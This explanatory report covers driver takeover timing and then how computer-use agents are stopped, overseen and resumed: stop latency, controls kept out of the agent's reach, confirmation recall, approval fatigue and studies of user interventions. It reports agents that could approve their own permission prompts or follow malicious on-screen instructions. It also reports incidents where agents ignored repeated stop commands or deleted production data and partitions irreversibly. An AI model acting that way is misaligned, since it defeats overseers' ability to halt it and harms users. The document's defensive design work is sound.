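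In an experiment with 41 people, this model identified more of the hazardous takeovers, and did so earlier, than versions that did not adjust to the driver. A car could use such a warning to help a struggling driver. Regulation 157 allows some help of this kind. When the driver takes over, the car can't automatically switch to another system that continuously steers or controls the speed, but it may reduce its steering support gradually, and its automatic emergency braking has to stay on.

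### What happens in takeovers on real roads

Wang and Zhou's dataset, ADAS-TO, contains 16,446 takeovers from everyday driving with Level 2 systems. It covers 364 drivers, 2,585 drives and 99 vehicle models. The recordings come from cars equipped with openpilot, a driver-assistance system whose users contributed many of the drives. In about two-thirds of the clips, the car's factory system was in control and openpilot only recorded. Each clip lasts 20 seconds, with the switch to manual driving in the middle. It combines road video with data on the car's movement and the driver's inputs.

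Drivers often switch off assistance for routine reasons, such as turning at a junction or stopping at a red light. Wang and Zhou removed these cases and kept 6,206 takeovers in which the car continued in its lane or behind another vehicle. They watched every clip they kept. A blind second labelling of 325 clips matched the first for 79% of them, so some routine manoeuvres probably remain.

In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged. The median lead was only 0.08 s, and many systems disengage because the driver brakes, so the order is partly a result of how the software works. Still, it shows that a system can record a switch to manual driving after the driver has intervened.

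In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle in front when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. For takeovers with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 s after disengagement.

Physics explains much of this delay. If $s$ is the gap, $c$ is the closing speed, and $b$ is how much harder the car is braking than the vehicle in front, the time to collision (TTC) changes at the rate

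$$\frac{d\,TTC}{dt} = -1 + \frac{s\,b}{c^2}$$

If neither vehicle brakes, the time to collision falls by one second every second. With a gap of 30 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, it starts to rise only once the driver brakes harder than 3.3 m/s². If the driver takes half a second to begin braking, the gap shrinks to 25 m and the required braking rises to 4 m/s². The time to collision therefore keeps falling until the driver brakes hard enough, even if they respond correctly.

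For the same reason, the 78.5% figure doesn't mean that taking over made these situations more dangerous. We can't tell from the data what would have happened if the system had stayed in control. The figure also includes small losses of margin as well as large ones. Across all takeovers with a closing gap, the median of the shortest time to collision fell from 12.8 s before disengagement to 8.7 s after it, which is still comfortable.

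Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 takeovers with signs of danger, such as very hard braking or a drift towards the edge of the lane. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead, and in 40% of those, the time to collision after the takeover was below two seconds. In 97 of the 323 cases, the vehicle ahead was visible in the video but missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded sensor data, so the system may not have detected the need for a takeover.

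Drivers were also more likely to take over when the car approached the vehicle ahead faster than a model of human braking predicted. This suggests some takeovers happen because the system brakes later than the driver would.

These results don't directly measure Level 3 takeovers. Level 2 drivers often take over without a request, so there may be no starting point for measuring takeover time. They should also already be watching the road, while a Level 3 driver may have to put down a phone first. In Zhang and colleagues' statistical model, a takeover that averages 2.15 s at Level 3 averages 1.62 s at Level 2.

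The dataset also contains only cases in which the system disengaged, so it can't show how often drivers should have taken over and didn't. That failure is probably the greater worry at Level 3. However, braking takes effect only after a delay at both levels, so a Level 3 time budget should extend well beyond the driver's first input.

### Should the time budget adapt to the driver?

Liang and colleagues argue that no fixed time budget can suit every driver and situation. They propose that the car predict the driver's takeover time and then add a buffer for completing the manoeuvre:

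$$\text{time budget} = \text{predicted takeover time} + \text{buffer}$$

If the car's cameras and traffic data explained half of the variance in the logarithm of takeover time in the lognormal example, $\sigma$ would fall from 0.6 to about 0.42. For a driver with a predicted median of 2.5 s, the car could then cover 99% of takeovers in 6.7 s instead of 10.1 s. For a driver with a predicted median of 5 s, perhaps because they are holding a tablet in heavy traffic, it would need 13.4 s. A fixed budget of 10.1 s would be too short for that driver about 5% of the time.

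It is unclear whether cars can predict this well. Liang and colleagues describe signals of visual attention as ready for use, but in their comparison of inputs they rate the evidence for those signals only as "emerging". They give the same rating to measures of the driver's mental state, such as heart rate.

The size of the buffer is also uncertain. Liang and colleagues compared the time budgets that ten studies recommended with the takeover times in those studies, and calculated an average buffer of 6.0 s. But most of the studies recommended the longest budget they had tested, or an even longer one. The average therefore depends heavily on which budgets they tested, and the best buffer could be longer. Another study tested four buffers and found that 4 s was the shortest that met its target for collisions.

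Liang and colleagues also propose that outcomes follow an inverted U, improving as the time budget grows and then declining once it is unnecessarily long. The improvement is well supported, since drivers with very little time tend to overreact, but the evidence for the decline is much weaker. The curve is a sketch rather than a fit to data, and the decline mainly represents inefficiency and a worse experience for the driver, while safety remains high.

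The main safety argument against long time budgets is that drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm and ignore it. This is plausible, since a driver who looks up and sees an empty road may go back to watching a film. But Liang and colleagues attribute the argument to a study that tested only 4 and 7 seconds, too short to show whether very long budgets cause harm. A study that tested budgets of up to 60 seconds concluded that 10 seconds was acceptable, and in another, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. A long budget may work well if the car explains why it is asking early and repeats the request as the deadline approaches.

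An adaptive system is also limited by how far ahead its sensors can detect a problem. If a car travelling at 130 km/h first detects a blocked lane 200 m ahead, its driver has 5.5 s to take over at that speed, even if they need longer. Slowing down gives the driver more time, since the car takes 13 s to cover 361 m at 100 km/h, compared with 10 s at 130 km/h. The car could also act before any request, for example by slowing down when the driver picks up a phone.

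Underestimating the driver's takeover time is worse than overestimating it. An overestimate interrupts the film a few seconds too soon, but an underestimate may leave the driver taking over in a panic or the car stopping on a motorway. Prediction is therefore best used to lengthen the time budget beyond a fixed minimum for drivers who seem likely to be slow, not to shorten it for those who seem quick. A fixed minimum is also easier to test than a car's predictions about its driver.

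## Stopping a computer-use agent and resuming its work

A car has to keep driving until someone takes over, but a computer-use agent can usually stop and wait without harming anyone. The difficulties are that some actions may already have been sent when the user presses stop, and that the screen may have changed by the time the agent resumes.

Suppose an agent is entering invoices into an accounting program, and its user notices that it has chosen the wrong customer. The user presses a stop key, and the agent's program stops sending clicks and keystrokes and releases any keys it was holding. The user then corrects the customer's name and tells the agent to continue.

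### Where the program checks for a stop signal

The program that sends the agent's clicks and keystrokes can check for a stop signal once per model turn or before every input event. Suppose model turns come 5 s apart and the program spends each turn typing a batch of text, sending an input event every 20 ms. The table compares the two designs, assuming the user is equally likely to press stop at any moment.

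| When the program checks | Longest stop latency | Average stop latency | Events sent after the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once per model turn | 5 s | 2.5 s | 125 on average |
| Before every input event | About 20 ms | About 10 ms | One at most |

Pressing and releasing a key are separate events, so 125 events produce about 62 characters, enough to fill in several wrong fields.

Checking before every event works only if the program sends events one at a time. Windows lets a program submit a long list of key presses in one call, and the program can't take them back. A slow application can also keep adding text for a moment after the agent has stopped, because it is still processing keystrokes it had already received. For a long action, such as holding down a key, the program has to keep checking throughout.

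If the user presses stop while the model is choosing its next action, the model's reply may arrive two seconds later, when the user is already typing. One solution is to number the periods in which the agent has control. The program attaches the current number to each request it sends to the model, and discards any reply to a request whose number is out of date.

### Keeping the stop control out of the agent's reach

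A model reads a stop message alongside its other input, which may include malicious instructions on a web page, so it may not obey the message. In the interruptibility principle of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues therefore advise developers to build shutdown and override mechanisms that operate "outside the agent's reasoning loop", have system-level privileges, and cannot be tampered with by the agent. They also cite a recommendation from Singapore's media and technology regulator that kill switches for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, should run on a separate control system.

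Under this principle, operators should be able to pause an agent, redirect it and reverse its actions as well as stop it, and developers should provide options between letting it run and shutting it down. In the invoice example, the user only needs to pause the agent. Shutting it down might lose its record of which invoices it had already entered.

Computer-use agents are unusually able to tamper with their controls, because the controls may be on the screen they operate. An agent that can click anywhere could click "Allow" on its own permission request. OpenAI blocks Codex from operating terminal apps or its own app, and from approving security and privacy prompts, to keep it from bypassing security policies. The command-line version of Claude leaves its terminal window out of its screenshots, so the model never sees the prompts addressed to the user. Bengio and colleagues report that Huawei's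 rules for agents on its HarmonyOS operating system forbid them from disabling the back key or the functions that close a program.

Claude's stop key also has a safeguard of this kind. When the user presses Esc, Claude's program keeps the key press from reaching the application in front. Anthropic says this prevents malicious on-screen instructions from using the key to dismiss dialogs. It should also help the user, because Esc would otherwise close a half-completed form as well as stop the agent. However, the user presumably can't press Esc for another purpose, such as leaving a full-screen video, without stopping Claude too.

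### Releasing the keyboard and pointer

An agent may be stopped while it is holding down a key. If it was holding Shift to select several cells, the operating system may continue to treat Shift as pressed, and the user's next click could extend the selection. The program therefore has to send the matching key release after it stops everything else.

A half-finished drag is harder to release safely, because letting go of the mouse button drops the file into whatever folder is under the pointer. The program should cancel the drag before releasing the button, which most applications allow.

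The agent may also have rearranged the screen. The command-line version of Claude hides other applications while it works, and shows them again when the user presses Esc or Claude finishes its turn. In the desktop version, users can turn off the automatic restoration.

However, a Claude session keeps its lock on the computer even after the user presses Esc. It takes the lock when it first uses the computer and holds it until the session exits. If a second Claude session tries to use the computer in the meantime, it gets an error naming the first. This prevents another session from moving windows while the user is correcting a mistake, but it also blocks other sessions when the first has finished its task and is only waiting for a new one. If a session crashes, Claude's software detects this and releases the lock.

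The lock doesn't restrict the user, and it would restrict another company's agent only if that agent checked for it. This limitation may matter more as people install several agents on one computer. GitHub (2026) added computer use to its Copilot assistant on macOS and Windows in October, and *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* (Friedman, 2026) announced it for Google's Gemini app in November. A lock in the operating system could apply to all of these agents.

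### While the person has control

If an agent works on the user's own desktop, the user can start typing as soon as the agent stops. An agent that works in a remote browser needs a takeover mode, which connects the user's mouse and keyboard to that browser.

OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes an early computer-use agent with its own remote browser, which the user could take over at any point. OpenAI also trained Operator to ask the user to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors. OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent in July 2025.

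ChatGPT agent kept the takeover mode. When a task requires a login, the agent pauses and asks the user to take control of the browser, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. It captures no screenshots until the user returns control, which helps keep the password out of the conversation history. But the browser keeps its cookies between sessions, so the agent may be able to use the account long after the takeover unless the user signs out or clears the cookies. *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Work, an AI tool capable of handling workloads* (Hale, 2026) describes another agentic interface that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in July 2026, and its handover controls may differ.

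In contrast, Bytebot, another desktop agent, records what users do during a takeover so that it can learn from them. According to Bytebot's *Takeover Mode*, it logs every click and key press and takes a screenshot for each action. The company warns users not to enter anything they don't want captured, and provides a separate desktop tab for logins that records nothing.

Whether an agent should record a takeover depends on why the person took over. In the invoice example, the agent could learn from a recording which customer the user rejected and which one they chose instead. During a login, the agent only needs to know whether the login succeeded. An agent could therefore leave recording off unless the user turns it on.

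A takeover also needs a clear end. If a Bytebot user leaves the task's page without releasing control, the task stays in takeover mode. Resuming automatically after a period of inactivity would avoid this but bring back the problems of an idle timer.

### Resuming on a changed screen

The agent's information about the screen may be out of date when it resumes. Suppose the invoice window has a Save button 840 pixels from the left edge of the screen and a Delete button 300 pixels to the left of that. The model had just sent the program a command to click Save when the user pressed stop. The user moves the window 300 pixels to the right to read a document behind it, which puts Delete where Save was. The user then corrects the customer's name and tells the agent to continue.

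Save is now 1,140 pixels from the left edge, and Delete is where Save used to be. If the program carries out the old request, it deletes the invoice.

To prevent this, the program should discard every action the model requested before the takeover and take a new screenshot before asking the model what to do next. The window could still move again while the model prepares its reply, which may take several seconds. Immediately before the click, the program can therefore compare the area around the target with the same area in the screenshot the model used. If the two differ noticeably, it cancels the click and sends the model a new screenshot. The comparison takes milliseconds, so there is far less time for something to change.

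The agent can also find the button by name. Windows and macOS describe the controls in most application windows to screen readers and other assistive software, and an agent can use the same descriptions to find Save wherever the window has moved. But if the user has opened a different invoice, the agent will save the wrong one.

The agent therefore has to check the state of the task as well as the position of the button. Suppose the user saved the corrected invoice and emailed it to the customer before returning control. The new screenshot shows an empty form. An agent that concludes the invoice was lost may enter it again and bill the customer twice. Before re-entering the invoice, the agent should look for its number in the list of saved invoices and check the sent mail. Users can make this easier by telling the agent what they did, and Bytebot recommends explaining each click in the chat.

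ChatGPT agent tries to continue the workflow from where it was before the user took over. If it can't, it may have to set up the run again or ask the user to take over again. Continuing this way makes sense after a login, because the user has probably changed little else. It is riskier after the user has corrected the task, because the earlier plan may contain the mistake the user stepped in to fix.

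### Undoing work that the agent left half done

A stop can also interrupt an operation that needs several steps. Suppose the agent is moving an invoice from one ledger to another by adding it to the second and then deleting it from the first. If the user presses stop between those steps, the invoice is in both ledgers.

Feng and colleagues leave open whether an agent should abort such a step or finish it, but the program can usually treat stopping and finishing as separate decisions. It stops sending input at once, so the agent can't delay giving the user control, and then offers to reverse or complete the unfinished operation.

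To reverse an operation, the program needs a record of it. Bengio and colleagues report that Google Cloud has proposed "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions into units that a user can reverse together. For the ledgers, the unit would contain both steps and the action that reverses each one. If the agent had completed only the first step, the program would remove the new copy and leave the original where it was.

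An application's undo command is a poor way to reverse an agent's work, because it usually keeps one history for everyone using the document. Suppose the agent fills in ten cells of a spreadsheet and the user then corrects one of them. Pressing undo ten times would reverse the user's correction and nine of the agent's entries, leaving the agent's first entry in place. Saving a copy of the file before the agent starts is more reliable, but restoring that copy also discards anything the user has added since.

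Some of an agent's effects are outside the computer. An agent can cancel an order or request a refund, but it can't take back an email that a customer has read. The Singapore Consensus makes whoever controls the execution environment responsible for reversing an agent's effects, which may be the organisation deploying the agent, the platform provider, or both. This is reasonable for an agent on a company's servers, but on a personal computer the user arguably controls the environment, and may have few ways to reverse anything.

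### Asking before consequential actions

Agents ask for confirmation before taking actions that can't be undone. The program that sends the clicks can enforce some of these requests without relying on the model. For example, it can enforce the rule that Claude, Codex and GitHub Copilot all follow of asking before they first control an application.

Requests about individual actions are harder to enforce. The program may receive only the screen coordinates of the model's next click, not the label "Pay" on the button there. Developers therefore often train the model to recognise consequential actions and ask first.

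When ChatGPT agent launched, OpenAI reported that its confirmation recall, the share of relevant actions for which it correctly asked the user first, was 91.0%. The two versions of Operator scored 90.8% and 92.1%, so the new agent was no clear improvement. OpenAI says that 91.0% is an underestimate because of limitations in the evaluation, and that a large fraction of the failures were false negatives, presumably cases where the agent behaved correctly but the test counted a failure.

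An agent is more likely to omit a confirmation request at some point in a longer task. If it takes ten actions that require confirmation and has an independent 91% chance of asking before each, it has a 61% chance of omitting at least one request. If half of the recorded failures were scoring errors, the true recall would be 95.5% and the chance of an omission would fall to 37%.

Recall was much higher for critical actions, at 100.0% for financial transactions and for changes to permissions, such as who can open a shared document, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. The missed confirmations in the overall figure were therefore probably for less serious actions.

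Recall doesn't count unnecessary requests, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. Its user would soon stop reading the requests. Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity have both identified this approval fatigue as a core weakness, according to Bengio and colleagues, who recommend that requests depend on an action's risk and on whether anyone can reverse it.

The person who receives the request may also be somewhere else. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, a computer-using agent can email a reviewer when it needs confirmation or missing information. The agent stays paused until the reviewer answers by email or in an activity panel. If nobody answers before the time limit, the workflow stops. This is a cautious fallback action because the agent never treats silence as approval. But the request usually goes to the person who set up the tool, who may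 know little about the invoice in question.

In its preview documentation, Microsoft warns developers not to treat the agent's requests to human reviewers as a "safety fail-safe". The model decides when to ask, so it may ask needlessly or fail to ask when it should. It may also request information it shouldn't have. Microsoft tells reviewers not to reply with passwords or card numbers, because the answers may remain in the organisation's logs. A takeover mode without recording is better for entering those details.

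A company that needs a person to approve every payment should therefore enforce the rule outside the model. For example, it could give the agent a bank login that can prepare payments but not release them. Then a missed confirmation request would leave the payment unreleased.

### Letting the user and agent work at the same time

Users and agents need fewer handovers if they don't share a pointer and windows. On a Mac, Codex works with its own cursor, and several agents can run in parallel, according to OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026). In *Codex App Computer Use*, Vaughan (2026) gives the example of a developer who keeps writing code while an agent operates a web browser in another window. MacStories' hands-on review, *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature*, confirms that the agents' cursors don't bring applications to the front.

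Claude's background windows arrived on the Mac in September 2026, according to Android Authority's *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously* (2026).

Windows users have fewer options. The Tech Outlook reported in May 2026 that Codex can't work in the background while someone uses the same Windows session. Claude has been able to operate Windows computers since April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026), but Anthropic describes background work only for macOS. A Windows user who wants to keep working can give the agent a virtual machine or a second computer.

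OpenAI says its Mac agents don't interfere with the user's work "in other apps", but that claim doesn't cover cases where both use the same app. Even in different apps, the user and agent share parts of the computer, as the table shows.

| What they share | How they can collide | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Clipboard | The user copies a paragraph just before the agent pastes, so the agent pastes the paragraph into an invoice | The agent enters text directly, or checks the clipboard before pasting |
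| Files | Both open a spreadsheet, and the agent's later save erases the user's changes | The agent checks whether the file has changed before saving |
| Focus | The agent opens something that appears in front of the user's work | The agent asks before any action likely to open another application |
| Accounts | The agent empties a shopping basket that the user is filling in another tab | The agent uses a separate account |

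OpenAI acknowledges that Codex can interact with the clipboard and with websites where the user is already signed in. It suggests asking Codex to use a different browser so that the user can keep using their own. This separates the tabs and cookies, but the browsers may still share a basket if both are signed in to the same shop.

Permissions don't prevent every collision. Anthropic gives the example of Claude clicking a link in an email, which may open in Chrome even though the user never allowed Claude to use Chrome. Anthropic can prevent Claude from seeing the Chrome window, but it can't stop the link from opening.

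When an agent works in the background, the user's ordinary typing and clicking also no longer show whether they want it to stop, so they need a separate stop control that is always within reach. They have to notice a problem before they can use that control. OpenAI advises users to cancel a task if Codex starts interacting with the wrong window, but someone writing a report in another window may not see that happen.

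## When people step into an agent's work

A stop control helps only if someone uses it. Several studies from 2026 recorded when people step in while agents browse the web, edit designs or write code, and what happens afterwards.

### Four ways of working with a web agent

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people working with an agent in the Chrome browser. Everyone did the same ten tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and ten more that they chose themselves. The agent highlighted each action it proposed, and the participant could let it proceed, pause it or take over. The resulting dataset, CowCorpus, contains 400 task recordings.

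The study defines an intervention as an unbroken run of steps in which the person has control. If the person picks two dates after the agent opens a flight search, that is one intervention of two steps. It also counts as returning control if the agent acts afterwards, for example by pressing Search. On the shared tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the person 1.6. On the tasks people chose themselves, the averages were 6.1 and 0.9. These averages imply about 500 human steps, but the paper reports 1,476, so it is unclear how much of the work people did.

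Participants stepped in to correct mistakes, to express a preference they hadn't thought to mention (such as a brand of toothpaste), and to handle things the agent couldn't, such as CAPTCHAs and awkward menus. The researchers used software to sort the participants into four groups by how often they intervened, how many steps they took, how late they stepped in, and how often they returned control.

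| Style | When people intervened | How often control returned to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Rarely, and usually late in the task | Low |
| Hands-on | Often, and fairly late | Medium |
| Hands-off | Hardly ever | Too few interventions to judge |
| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier | High |

The paper gives no percentages for the last column. Its definition also makes some people look more reluctant to return control than they were. Someone who performs the final step of a task counts as having kept control, even though the agent has nothing left to do. This probably explains part of the low rate in the takeover group, whose members tended to step in late. With 20 people in four groups, each style describes only a handful of participants.

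### Predicting the next intervention

Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict, before each of the agent's actions, whether the person would step in. Each model receives the earlier steps, a screenshot, a text description of the page's controls and the agent's proposed action. It outputs either "ask the user" or "continue". The test covered 251 steps, and people had intervened at 37 of them. The counts in the table are calculated from the paper's published rates.

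| Method | Steps predicted correctly | Interventions predicted, out of 37 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 85.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Always ask | 14.7% | 37 | 214 |
| GPT-4o | 74.1% | 8 | 36 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68.1% | 12 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.1% | 16 | 59 |
| Gemma 27B before training | 23.9% | 34 | 188 |
| Gemma 27B after training | 85.3% | 8 | 8 |

The paper's headline improvement of 61.4–63.4% is in percentage points and compares two models before and after training. Untrained Gemma chose to ask at nearly every step, so most of its gain came from learning to choose "continue". After training, it was no more accurate than a rule that always continues. It was still more useful than that rule because it was right half the times it chose to ask, but it missed 29 of the 37 interventions. The commercial models in the comparison date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may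 do better.

In a follow-up, 16 people used a version of the agent that asked for input only when a model predicted an intervention. They rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original participants rated the earlier version. However, 12 of the 16 were new to the study, and participants weren't randomly assigned to the two versions. The ratings also don't show whether the agent asked at the right moments. With predictions this unreliable, users still need to be able to step in at any time.

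### When both edit the same design

People and agents can also work on the same document at once. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied this with professional designers in Figma, a design program where several people can edit one canvas.

In the first study, 10 designers watched an agent build web pages step by step. Most wanted to join in as it worked, for instance by reusing a finished element or showing the agent a change instead of describing it. But the agent tracked changes to the canvas without recording who had made them, so it sometimes reversed or misread designers' edits. If a designer moved a button while the agent was adding a photo, the agent might treat the new position as an error and move the button back. Designers who experienced such problems avoided editing while the agent was running.

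The researchers then built a second agent, Cleo, that distinguishes the designer's changes from its own. It revises its plan only if the designer's changes conflict with the plan or suggest a new direction. Twelve designers used Cleo for two tasks, then watched recordings of their work and explained what they had done. The study covered 255 turns, each made up of a request and the agent's work on it. Designers often did several things in one turn, so the shares of turns for each action add up to more than 100%.

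| What the designer did during the turn | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Watched the agent | 70.2% |
| Left the agent to work and did something else | 69.4% |
| Worked alongside it, by editing or reusing its output | 33.7% |
| Gave it further instructions or a new task | 26.7% |
| Stopped it | 7.1% |

Designers usually delegated when their own work mattered more than the agent's. They worked alongside it when they had nothing else to do and found it easier to show a change than to explain it. They tended to stop the agent when they didn't know how to correct it or thought it couldn't do the task.

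Designers stepped in because the agent's work was poor in 15.3% of turns, and because the agent had misunderstood the task in 10.6%. They also stepped in to get results sooner (14.5%), to refine details (9.8%) or because the unfinished design gave them an idea (4.3%). So even an agent that made no mistakes would need to yield.

Even when an agent can tell who made an edit, the person's intent may be unclear. If a designer turns one heading blue, they may want every heading blue or only that one. Son and colleagues recommend that agents consider the intended scope before copying a change elsewhere. Their study did not compare the two agents on the same tasks, so it can't show how much Cleo's tracking reduced conflicts.

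### Do more interruptions mean worse agents?

The largest field studies cover coding agents, which mostly edit files and run commands instead of clicking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Newer users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted nearly twice as often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions, although The Decoder reported that they did not intervene much more often.

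The interruption rate alone can't show whether an agent is getting worse. Leaving aside interruptions for other reasons, the rate is roughly the share of turns with a problem multiplied by the share of those problems that prompt the user to interrupt. If 10% of turns have a problem and users interrupt half of those turns, the rate is 5%. It rises to 9% if users interrupt 90% of those turns instead, or if they still interrupt half but 18% of turns have a problem.

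Anthropic attributes the increase to a change in how people supervise. People who approve every action rarely need to interrupt because they can refuse the next one, but once they let the agent run, they have to stop it when something goes wrong. The reasons for interrupting fit this explanation only partly. Users interrupted to supply missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to continue alone in 7%. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if they watched no more closely. People who found the agent frustrating may also have given up long before their 750th session.

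Interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A better agent could explain both changes, but staff may also have changed how they used it.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. Users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns. This rate stayed stable even though the share of sessions in which agents wrote nearly all the committed code more than doubled in eight months. In 45.7% of turns, users pushed back after the agent had finished, so interruptions are a small part of the corrections people make.

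A language model rated each session by how well it succeeded, and many of the 50 lowest-rated sessions ended in an interruption. The interruptions may have caused the low ratings, because an agent that is stopped early can't deliver anything.

A better test of supervision is to plant known errors and count how many of them people catch. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes such a test with permission requests. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one request that the researchers had replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also used the result to promote an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the decline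 within sessions is evidence of approval fatigue.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review.

Experienced users probably interrupt agents more often because they supervise differently, more than because the agents are worse. This doesn't establish that they catch more problems. Researchers could test that by planting the same errors in a running agent's work for new and experienced users. Comparisons with Anthropic's earlier figures will be difficult because in August 2026 the company made the automated check the default for most individual and team plans, so many new users no longer start by approving each action.

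### When people could not stop or repair the work

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 publicly reported failures, including some in which people noticed a problem but could do little about it. They started with 3,754 records from two public databases of AI incidents, and searched for 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. Removing duplicates left 950 candidates. They excluded 255 of these because the system wasn't an agent, no actual failure or harm occurred, or the failure didn't arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it.

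A check of 280 records outside the search results found another 23 that qualified, which suggests the search missed about 230 in all. The definition of an agent is also broad. In 453 of the 695 incidents, the system had little autonomy, and many of these involved chatbots.

The researchers identified 12 types of failure, three of which concern stopping or repairing an agent's work. One incident can belong to several types.

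| Type of failure | Incidents | Incidents with a highly autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|
| The problem was visible, but there was no time to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over control failed | 42 | 17 |
| Nobody could undo or properly repair the result | 42 | 20 |

These counts don't show how common such failures are, because the databases depend on public reports and probably contain too many severe cases.

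A director at Meta who works on AI alignment saw the agent OpenClaw deleting emails from her inbox and sent it repeated stop commands from her phone. It kept deleting them until she reached her computer and ended the process. By then, she had lost more than 200 emails.

In another incident, a coding agent in the Cursor editor deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. UN rules give a driver longer than that to respond to a takeover request, and in this case nobody had received a request. A faster stop button would probably not have helped. The agent was using an access token that the company had obtained for managing domain names, but the token also gave permission to delete production data. A token without that permission would have prevented the loss.

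Some damage can be impossible to repair even after the agent stops. Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache, using a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Another agent, while exploring a gym's booking system, removed a member from a waiting list and couldn't restore their place. That member had never used the agent and had no way to stop it.

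### What researchers have not measured

Researchers have measured much more about how drivers take over than about how desktop users do. The table compares the driving research with the software agent studies described above.

| Quantity | Drivers | Users of software agents |
|---|---|---|
| How often people step in | Recorded in some road data | Measured for web and coding agents |
| Time from a request to the first deliberate input | Measured in many simulator studies | Not reported |
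| Quality of the first actions after a takeover | Measured by braking, steering and time to collision | Not reported |
| Failures to step in when necessary | Missing from data that record only takeovers | Measured for permission requests, but not for running agents |
| Time needed to understand the situation | Measured only indirectly | Not reported |

The last gap matters most because a driver can see most of what they need by looking at the road and the instruments, but an agent may have changed files and accounts that are no longer on the screen. If a user stops an agent partway through entering its fifteenth invoice, they need to know whether it saved that invoice and whether it emailed the customer. They could start typing within a second and still bill the customer twice, so the time to the first input is a poor measure of whether they understand the situation. A better endpoint would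 be the first correct action, or the moment when the user can accurately say what the agent has finished.

In CowCorpus, people spent an average of 23.9 seconds in control per shared task. This time covers all of their actions, and participants had usually been watching the agent, so it doesn't show how long someone would need after being away.

*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times for programmers of 10–15 minutes after an on-screen interruption during bug fixing, and 30–60 minutes during architecture or security work. This is only a rough comparison for someone taking over from an agent, because the programmers already knew the work they were returning to. The person taking over may have to learn the agent's work first, although a simple form might take only seconds to check.

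A good record of the agent's work could shorten this time. Mirsky and colleagues recommend that software track responsibilities and unfinished commitments as an agent runs. Researchers could stop an agent at the same point for two groups of users, give only one group such a record, and compare how long each takes to continue correctly.

### A short test for stopping and resuming

Developers can test the machine's side of a handover more easily. The following procedure uses a disposable copy of a computer and a task with a known correct result, such as entering 30 invoices.

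1. **Set the pass criteria.** For example, the agent must send no input more than 100 milliseconds after the stop signal, and the final records must contain no duplicates.
2. **Interrupt at random.** Choose a random moment in each run and send the signal the way a user would, such as with the stop key or from a phone.
3. **Record the stop latency.** Use a log that the agent can't alter, and keep it running for several minutes in case a delayed command or background process is still active.
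4. **Count the actions after the signal.** Include file changes and network requests as well as clicks and keystrokes, and check that the agent has released every key.
5. **Change something and resume.** Move a window, correct one record and complete another, then let the agent finish. Check that it kept the correction and did not repeat the completed work.

The report should give the longest stop latency as well as the average, because one late click can delete a file.

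Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty. If each trial has the same probability $p$ of failure and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is $(1-p)^{300}$. This equals 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

With no failures in 300 trials, the developers can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, someone who stops the agent five times a day would see a failure about every 20 days. When there are no failures, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

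The calculation applies only to conditions like those in the test. If the stop signal fails only on a slow network, 300 trials on a fast one will not reveal the problem. Repeating one task 300 times may also test only a few situations, so the trials should cover different tasks and applications.

Random interruptions can also miss brief but dangerous steps. If a risky operation lasts nine seconds in a 30-minute task, each random stop has a 0.5% chance of landing in it, and there is a 22% chance that all 300 will miss it. Developers should therefore add trials that deliberately interrupt each risky step, and report them separately because they aren't a random sample of the agent's working time.

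## Mode confusion and how to prevent it

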